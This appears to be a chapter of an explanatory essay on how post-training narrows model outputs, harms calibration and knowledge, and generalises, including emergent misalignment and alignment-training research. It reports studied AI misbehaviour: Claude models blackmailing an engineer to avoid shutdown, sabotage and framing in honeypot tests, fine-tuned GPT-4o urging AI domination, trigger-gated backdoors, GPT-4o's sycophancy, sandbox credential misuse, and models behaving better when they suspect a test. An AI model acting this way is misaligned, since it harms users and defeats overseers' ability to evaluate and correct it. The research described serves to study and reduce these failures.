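Post-training makes a model more reliable largely by concentrating probability on a few outputs. This helps when a task has one right answer, but it can do harm when a user wants a range of answers or wants the model to adapt to an unfamiliar person or situation.

### Training towards one answer

Suppose that 70% of the people in an office drink tea and 30% drink coffee, and a model has to predict what the next person will order. If it learns from a cross-entropy loss, as in pre-training, it does best by giving tea a probability of 70%. A reward for correct guesses has a different effect. If the model answers "tea" with probability $q$, its expected reward is

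$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. A model that always answers "tea" is right 70% of the time, while one that answers "tea" 70% of the time is right only 58% of the time.

The model that always answers "tea" is also harder to steer. Suppose the prompt says the next person is carrying a certain mug, and coffee drinkers are ten times as likely as tea drinkers to carry one. By Bayes' rule, this clue multiplies the odds of coffee by ten. A model that started at 70% tea raises its probability of coffee from 30% to 81%, but one that started at 99.9% tea raises it only from 0.1% to 1%.

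*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of the information in a prompt. One is to draw out an ability the model already has. For example, three English sentences with their French translations show a base model that it should translate, but they don't teach it French. The other is to give the model new information to adapt to, such as five emails by a person whose writing style it must infer. The paper uses the term "in-context steerability" for the ability to adapt to such new information.

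One study compared base models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families with their post-trained versions on tasks that need steering, such as predicting a person's survey answers from that person's earlier ones. Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what developers train for. On tests of general ability, post-training raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The researchers tried three prompt formats on each post-trained model and counted the best result, so an unfamiliar format probably doesn't explain the difference.

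Post-training damaged the models' probabilities more than their accuracy. On questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, Gemma's accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4%. But its average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which means the typical probability it gave to the person's actual answer fell from about 22% to under 2%. When the post-trained model was wrong, it gave the right answer almost no probability.

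### Training for a range of answers

Sorensen and colleagues propose a remedy called Spectrum Tuning, a kind of supervised fine-tuning that starts from the base model. Each training text contains a task description followed by a series of outputs from one source, such as one person's answers to a survey. They shuffle the outputs and, in a fifth of cases, leave out the description. The model learns to predict each output from everything before it, and only the outputs count towards the loss. If the description is missing, the first output doesn't count either, because the model has too little information to predict it. They train for a single pass through the data, since further passes could teach the model to expect those particular outputs.

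To predict the first output well, the model has to spread its probability over everything that fits the description. It then has to adjust that distribution to the outputs it has seen in order to predict later ones.

The researchers tested Spectrum Tuning on tasks from sources outside the training data. On multiple-choice tasks, it gave a lower loss than the base model in 14 of 15 comparisons, but it improved accuracy in only 3 and lowered it in 2. On free text, it matched the base model in 28 of 33 comparisons. When a model had to reproduce a known distribution, such as the spread of answers in a poll, from a description, Spectrum Tuning did better than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons and matched it in another 10.

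The researchers also set 22 tasks with many valid answers and counted the different valid answers each model gave in 100 attempts. The counts are averages over the three families.

| What the prompt contained | Base model | Post-trained model | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Three examples | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Both | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

The Spectrum-tuned models had a large advantage over the base models only when the prompt contained no examples. On general ability, they were about as good as the base models and worse than the usual post-trained ones. When Sorensen and colleagues applied the same training to models that had already been through post-training, the results were nearly as good, with 33.4 different answers from a description alone. Fairly short further training could therefore largely undo what ordinary post-training had done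 to these models.

### How similar the answers become

According to *Training language models for controlled stochasticity*, Qwen3 chooses Wednesday about 80% of the time when someone asks it for a random weekday. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when all the options should be equally likely, post-trained models gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. Sometimes the favourite's logit was more than 14 above its rival's, which makes the favourite over a million times as likely. A sampling temperature of 2 halves that gap but still leaves odds of about 1,000 to one.

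Open-ended requests are harder to judge because there is no correct distribution to compare with. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 such requests. It used another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were, on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

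*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) shows that these figures make the answers look more alike than they are. A metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief express different ideas, but both are short answers to the same request. Such pairs have a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceed 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, so the models do repeat ideas.

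It is also unclear how varied people's answers would be. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test of 15 newer models, 81% of the metaphors about time involved a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of what the crowd workers submitted.

Finding out what post-training contributes requires following a single model through its stages. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) did this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* by testing Olmo 3 models with 7 billion weights on 15 tasks. The table gives the average change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

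| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Chat model | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The reasoning model's fine-tuning examples came from two teacher models, while the chat model's came from a wider range of sources. This suggests the breadth of the examples matters as much as the training method. But the chat model's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned reasoning model, so the two rows are not independent.

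On many tasks, the models' wording became more varied after post-training, but the meaning of their answers became less varied. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the fall in variety remained on a set of short programming tasks, and 83% remained on a test of following exact instructions.

Loss of variety isn't universal. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that the variety of a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model's outputs fell at every stage of post-training, but *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs vary more than the data they should match.

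### Why the answers converge

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that training with a KL penalty leads to few kinds of answer even when it works perfectly. Their argument starts from the optimum of that objective, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. For any two answers $a$ and $b$, the odds at the optimum are therefore

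$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

Developers often use a small $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.001 and one answer's reward is 0.01 higher than another's, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the rewards are equal, the odds don't change however small $\beta$ is, so a correct proof that was a hundred times rarer than another correct proof stays a hundred times rarer.

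Equal rewards explain why training doesn't add variety among good answers, but not why variety falls. At the optimum, two answers with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as before training. Training narrows the choice between two good answers only if their rewards differ or if it misses the optimum, for instance because it happened to sample only one of them.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing reward itself and treats the KL penalty as counteracting it. The two accounts are compatible, since a strong penalty keeps a model close to its reference, and GX-Chen and colleagues are mainly concerned with weak ones. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty keeps an answer's probability above zero if it was above zero in the reference model. This rules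 out a complete collapse, but a probability as low as one in a billion would be useless in practice.

Human raters can create the differences in reward that narrow a model's answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and found that raters tended to call the answer that a base model found more probable the more helpful one. Suppose the reward is an answer's true value plus a bonus for typical text, $\alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Among answers of equal true value, the optimum is then

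$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

This works like a lower sampling temperature. If $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the exponent is 3, and three equally good jokes with base probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% end up at 78%, 17% and 5%. Outputs become less varied, much as they do under strong guidance in image models, though here the user hasn't asked for it.

There is good evidence that raters are biased toward typical answers, but the size of the bias is less certain. Answers can have merits other than correctness, and some of the more typical ones may simply have been clearer. The estimate of $\alpha$, about 0.6, is also based on typicality per token, so it doesn't tell us how much the bias sharpens the distribution of whole answers.

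Some repetition comes more directly from the post-training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that the researchers Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in that data.

### Getting variety back

When good answers differ only in how common they were before post-training, a reward bonus for the rare ones can make them as likely as the common ones at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues add this bonus in a method called MARA. By the formula for the odds, an answer a hundred times rarer than the common one needs a bonus of $\beta \ln 100$, or 0.46 when $\beta = 0.1$. In their experiments, MARA increased variety without lowering quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

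Users can't change the reward, but they can recover some of the lost variety by changing the request. Verbalized sampling asks the model for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, instead of one joke. The most typical response to such a request is a varied list. Zhang and colleagues tested this on poems with a Tulu model of 70 billion weights. The base model scored 45.4% on their measure of variety. With ordinary requests, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference optimisation, but with verbalized sampling it stayed at around 30%.

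People also rated the variety of the results, on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| Five at once | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| Five with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for five at once. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories.

Rewording a request can also help, but it is harder to say how much. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify. But the labelling model could classify fewer answers with this prompt, and the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly.

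### Confidence

A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into bands by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bands. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the calibration of six models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects.

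| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 | 24.5 |

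Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated after post-training. Average calibration error rose by about 16 percentage points, of which 13 came from post-training itself and the rest from the chat format. The format matters because models assign higher confidence to an answer when it appears as their own. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the same answer into the user's message and asked how likely it was to be correct, the models' confidence fell by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on how they asked. Calibration error fell by 10 to 26 points, so this is an easy way to get a more accurate confidence estimate.

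The problem also affects answers in a model's own words. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measures confidence by how often a model's samples agree in meaning, and finds that this measure works well for base models but not after reinforcement learning for instruction following. Scoring rules probably contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most tests give no points for either "I don't know" or a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score.

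Post-training doesn't seem to erase a model's information about how likely its answers are to be correct. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction for confidence in base models' internal activity. Adding this direction to the post-trained versions changed how much confidence they expressed. This resembles Laubrock's finding that models can represent information that their answers don't use. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), further supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning restored good calibration in a small Qwen model.

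### Forgotten facts

Retraining can also remove some of a model's knowledge. An average score can hide this loss because gains on some questions offset it, even though learning one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compared nearly 30 pairs of models question by question. They counted the questions that each model got right before a stage of training and wrong afterwards, and those that changed from wrong to right.

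Lucky guesses make it harder to count how many facts a model forgets. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 four-option questions right both before and after training, but 80 answers have gone from right to wrong and 80 from wrong to right. If it guesses evenly whenever it doesn't know, its 300 wrong answers imply that about 100 of its right answers were lucky. The researchers assume 30% of these, the later error rate, will turn wrong, so they subtract 30 from the 80 and count 50 forgotten facts. The true count may be lower, because a model that still didn't know those 100 answers and guessed again would get about 75 of them wrong.

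Even with this correction, Harmon and colleagues found only low to moderate forgetting after instruction tuning, mostly in questions about culture and general knowledge, along with gains in mathematics. Reasoning training that started from a base model caused similar losses and larger gains. Bigger models generally forgot less. Many earlier studies had reported severe forgetting, but they often trained a model on one narrow task after another, whereas Harmon and colleagues mostly tested released models whose developers had used broader data. Forgetting was worst after narrow training. Models trained heavily on code forgot a lot, although some of the apparent loss came from answers in the wrong format, such as a number where the test required a letter. A fact counted as forgotten may therefore still be in the model but harder to draw out.

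### Which uses bear the cost

For most uses, post-training is meant to narrow the range of outputs. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo reasoning model solved 93% of grade-school mathematics problems on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, although both solved nearly all of them within 16 attempts. The reasoning model's stories were 63% less varied than the base model's, but a judging model preferred them more than 97% of the time. Someone who wants a single story, summary or working program is better off with the post-trained model.

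This loss affects people who need many different outputs. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how reinforcement learning often lowers a model's chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts, even as it raises the chance of success on the first. Developers who use models to write training data have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 mathematics questions each, then fine-tuned smaller models on them. Questions from ordinary requests lowered the smaller models' average accuracy from 32.8% to 30.6%, while questions from the best form of verbalized sampling raised it to 37.5%.

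Researchers who use models to stand in for survey respondents need the minority answers as well as the common one. The Olmo reasoning model lost 78% of its variety on a set of prompts about contested values. A writer who wants drafts in an unusual style depends on in-context steerability. Calibration matters most when a program acting for someone has to decide whether its guess about that person's wishes is likely enough to be right to act on without asking. A base model would often suit these users better, but many companies don't offer access to theirs.

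## Does behaviour trained on some examples carry over to other situations?

No set of training examples fully determines how a model will behave in a new situation. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 conversations in which it declines to diagnose an illness and suggests seeing a doctor. The model could fit these examples by declining to diagnose, by avoiding all medical questions, or by avoiding firm answers about anything. All three rules predict the training answers equally well, so the loss doesn't determine which one the model follows. That depends on what the model learned in pre-training and on which changes to the weights are easiest for training to make.

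Trained behaviour can therefore spread too little or too far. It spread too little in Anthropic's Claude 4 models of 2025. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues explain in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that most of the training meant to make these models helpful and harmless consisted of ordinary chats. That had been enough for earlier models, which people used mainly for chatting. But in fictional tests that gave them tools and a goal, the Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

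When behaviour spreads too far, training on one subject changes traits that seem to have nothing to do with it.

### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found by accident that training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the study, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious or dangerous answers to a set of questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. For example, when asked for philosophical thoughts, it sometimes suggested that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment, using "misalignment" to mean behaviour that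 conflicts with what developers and users want.

The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that a model trained on the same requests with secure code showed no misalignment. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure code when the users in the examples had asked for it for educational purposes. The code alone therefore can't explain the effect, since the same answers led to different results depending on the request. The amount of data also mattered, as training on 500 different examples produced little misalignment.

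The fine-tuned model behaved differently from a "jailbroken" model, one whose refusals someone has deliberately disabled. It refused harmful requests much more often, yet gave worse answers on several other tests. In another experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a particular trigger. The resulting model was misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a test without the trigger would not have detected the misalignment.

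The rate also depends on the model and the format of the question. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026), Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School notes that the rate reached about 50% in some newer models, and that models gave misaligned answers more readily when a question's format resembled the training data. He stresses that commercial models don't behave this way by default.

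Training on many subjects besides insecure code can have this effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones.

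A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests was affected about as much, so the bad examples must do more than undo safety training. When good and bad examples were mixed, 25% bad health advice was enough to cause mild misalignment, but it took 75% bad code.

### A change of character

The leading explanation builds on Marks, Lindsey and Olah's persona selection model. A base model learns to imitate the many kinds of people and fictional characters in its pre-training text. Post-training then picks out one character, the Assistant, for the model to portray. On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

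This could happen in a model that gives a careful assistant a weight of 99.9% and a malicious character a weight of 0.1%. If the careful assistant leaves a security flaw in its code without mentioning it 1% of the time, and the malicious character does so 50% of the time, then by Bayes' rule each flawed example multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50. Two examples raise its weight from 0.1% to about 71%, and a third raises it to 99%. But if the user asked for flawed code for a class, both characters would supply it, so the odds would stay the same. This agrees with the control in which educational requests prevented the effect.

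These numbers are invented, and real fine-tuning changes the weights gradually and needs far more than three examples. The calculation also leaves out characters such as an honest but careless programmer, who would fit the insecure code just as well. A complete explanation would have to show why fine-tuning favours a malicious character over a careless one.

Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a set of 2.1 million. Researchers call these directions features, and many respond to a recognisable kind of text. The team trained the autoencoder on pre-training text, ran the original and misaligned models on the same 44 questions, and ranked the features by how much more active they were in the misaligned model. They then added each of 1,000 promising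 features to the original model's activations and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers.

The most powerful of the ten features activated mainly on quotations from morally dubious characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity separated all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. That activity had already risen when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models' answers still looked normal. Several other features activated on sarcasm and satire, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

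Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number per answer and carries much less information than a written example, so the training probably drew on something the model already represented. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

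In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public weights. Adding a single feature to a well-behaved model produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents from a pre-training collection for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

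If researchers find a feature by comparing a model before and after misaligned training, the training might have produced it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) instead identifies the relevant directions before any misaligned training and compares their effects with those of random directions. This is better evidence that the persona existed before the training.

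If bad training mostly selects an existing character, a little good training should select the old one again. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. With a similar amount of correct health advice instead, 0.5% were misaligned. However, after longer training of both kinds, the model given health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one given secure code. Good advice on another subject seems to have stopped the misbehaviour from spreading without fully removing the tendency to write insecure code.

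### Does one character explain it?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that a fine-tuned model's misbehaviour depends heavily on how close a question is to the training data. They ran the original models on the training prompts and on 822 questions from real users, and measured the distance between each question's activation and the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the further a question was from the training data, the less evil the answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and a judging model's "evilness" score averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. These results count against the idea that fine-tuning simply installs an evil character, which should misbehave wherever a question gives it an opening.

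This correlation makes the prediction look more exact than it is, because each data point is an average over up to 20 questions. Paraphrasing a question or adding a few random tokens to it could also change the evilness score a great deal, and distance did not predict these changes. Still, the broad pattern held in all 12 cases. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that misalignment spreads unevenly, and that a model's activations before fine-tuning partly predict which questions it will affect.

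Format also had a large effect. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Misalignment rates differed by about half on average, and the advice format produced more misalignment.

They also tested whether all misaligned models share one internal direction, as earlier work had suggested. In models trained on bad medical and financial advice, the directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Between medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was −0.04. The difference mattered in practice for an Olmo model trained on medical advice:

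| Direction removed from the model's activations | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| Its own misalignment direction | 1.3% |
| The direction from a copy trained on insecure code | 15.3% |

Li and colleagues also instructed the original models to act evil. This produced higher evilness scores than fine-tuning did, but the scores had no consistent relationship with distance. They fell as distance grew in one model and rose in another. Fine-tuning on bad examples therefore isn't equivalent to telling a model to act evil.

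These results are strong evidence against the idea that the model adopts a single evil character in every situation. They are weaker evidence against a looser version of the explanation, in which different training data make different characters more likely and the prompt affects which one appears. Wang and colleagues had already found that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. However, the looser version predicts less. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether it can fully explain the model's behaviour.

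Another possibility is that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests an experiment to distinguish this from a shift towards a harmful character. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while training it to keep answering questionnaires in different characters' voices as the base model does. If the Assistant still became harmful, a shift of character would be enough to explain the change.

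The accounts have different practical consequences for anyone who fine-tunes a model. If a common character is responsible, monitoring a few features might catch most cases. If the effect depends on the data, developers also need tests that resemble each new dataset, and a fix that works after one kind of training may make the behaviour worse after another. Screening the data isn't enough either, because training data that looks harmless can also shift a model's behaviour, as Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*.

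### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an ordinary update to GPT-4o, a model that hundreds of millions of people were using in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Reinforcement learning for ChatGPT combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and included changes to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked good separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made this worse because they can favour agreeable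 answers.

A small change in the balance of rewards can have a large effect. Suppose the main reward signal scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If ratings have a weight of 0.5, the frank answer leads by 0.05. If they have a weight of 0.8, the flattering answer leads by 0.1. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.05$ and two answers that started out equally likely, the optimal policy favours the frank answer by 2.7 to 1 at the first weight and the flattering answer by 7.4 to 1 at the second. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights, or an experiment that tests each change separately, so its explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. It describes a form of reward over-optimisation in which the imperfect reward is users' momentary approval.

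Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour, and a small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy either. The company had to choose between the positive figures and the testers' impressions, and it released the model.

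The user trial was badly suited to finding this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had probably helped cause it. A model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well in such a trial. Users may also enjoy a flattering answer even if weeks of flattery would leave them worse off. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI conceded that the update put too much weight on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

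By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. This reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to treat problems of personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good.

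### Teaching reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tried to get good behaviour to spread further. Their main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and three fictional tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to achieve a goal. Developers call such tests honeypots. On average, Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

The researchers concluded that the model's safety training hadn't covered this kind of situation, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about how AI systems behave in dramatic stories. In one test, it misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. This fits the idea that post-training had shaped a particular character, which the model portrayed less consistently under another name.

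Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious remedy, which was to train on cases like those in the tests. They generated thousands of similar scenarios and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 answers in which it behaved well, but this helped surprisingly little. Training worked much better when they generated the answers with extra instructions that encouraged the model to explain its ethical reasoning, then removed those instructions before training. In a third dataset, the user, rather than the AI, faced a dilemma and asked for advice. The model gave a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

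| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the tests, with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More cases like the tests, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

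Training on the advice data gave the same result as training on 28 times as much data that resembled the tests. Kutasov and colleagues round this result to zero in their summary. The advice conversations involved no tools and no threat to the model, so the good behaviour carried over to a very different situation.

A separate automated audit, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour, showed the advantage of the advice data more clearly. Training on cases like the tests reduced misalignment in the tests but not in this audit. The model trained on advice did best in the audit's overall category for misaligned behaviour. Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on cases like the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such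 cases.

The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude produced the advice data by drafting a dilemma, improving it, writing an answer, and then rewriting the answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the last rewrite, misbehaviour in the tests was 19%, hardly lower than with no further training, so the unfamiliar setting did little by itself. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that explaining why an action is right works better than only showing the right action, though the rewrite may have improved the answers in other ways too.

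Adding tool descriptions and more complicated system prompts to ordinary chat exercises in reinforcement learning produced a small but significant improvement in the honeypot tests, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. Giving the model documents about AI conduct before post-training also reduced misbehaviour.

All these experiments used Sonnet- and Haiku-class models, which are smaller than Anthropic's largest. The researchers also tried many versions of their datasets, which may slightly inflate the best test scores. This could hardly explain a fall from 22% to 1%, but it makes the separate audit a more trustworthy measure of how far the improvement spread.

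More recent experience has been less encouraging. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic and co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who found a dataset whose effects spread widely but also several whose effects did not, and who admit that they don't fully understand the difference. A developer therefore still has to test each new dataset to find out how far its effects spread.

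### When a model suspects a test

Such tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, much as a driver slows down near a speed camera. Let $s$ be the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test, $a$ its rate of misbehaviour when it does, and $b$ its rate when it doesn't. The test then measures

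$$m = s\,a + (1-s)\,b$$

If $s$ is 96%, $a$ is zero and $b$ is 20%, the measured rate is 0.8%. In real use, the model might suspect a test 5% of the time, and the rate would then be 19%.

The 96% figure is real, but the rates of misbehaviour in the example are invented. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model may not have acted on that thought, but the remaining 4% of cases are too few to measure well how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. A test with 1,000 cases would include only 40 of them. Even if the model behaved perfectly in all 40, its true rate of misbehaviour in such cases could still be as high as 7%, at the 95% confidence level.

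Anthropic's own results for the same model are hard to interpret for this reason. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment, the model used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5. The new model also voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The improvement may well be genuine, but the two percentages don't measure how much of it would remain if the model didn't suspect a test.

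More realistic tests should help, but models can recognise well-known tests more easily as descriptions of them enter pre-training data. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose pre-training had ended before Anthropic published its blackmail scenario, but developers of newer models can't do the same.

Researchers can also steer the model's internal activations, as they do to change a text's sentiment. If they weaken the model's representation of being in a test and its behaviour gets worse, the original score was too favourable. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on test awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering worked better than complex methods. The method depends on finding the direction that represents being in a test, and steering might also change behaviour in other ways.

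Reading a model's written reasoning is easier, but it reveals a suspicion of being tested only if the model writes it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As this ability grows, counting written suspicions becomes a less reliable way to measure how often a model has recognised a test.

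## Does it work better to teach the wanted behaviour before post-training?

Post-training often changes behaviour only in situations like those in its examples. Some researchers therefore try to shape a model earlier, while it is still learning from large amounts of text. Their argument builds on the idea that post-training mostly selects among patterns the base model already has. Suppose a base model could play two assistants that behave identically in ordinary chats, but one of them resists being shut down. Fine-tuning on ordinary chats fits both equally well, so if the second assistant has a 20% probability after pre-training, it keeps that probability. Pre-training text that lowered the probability to 2% would make the finished model safer in a situation that post-training never covered.

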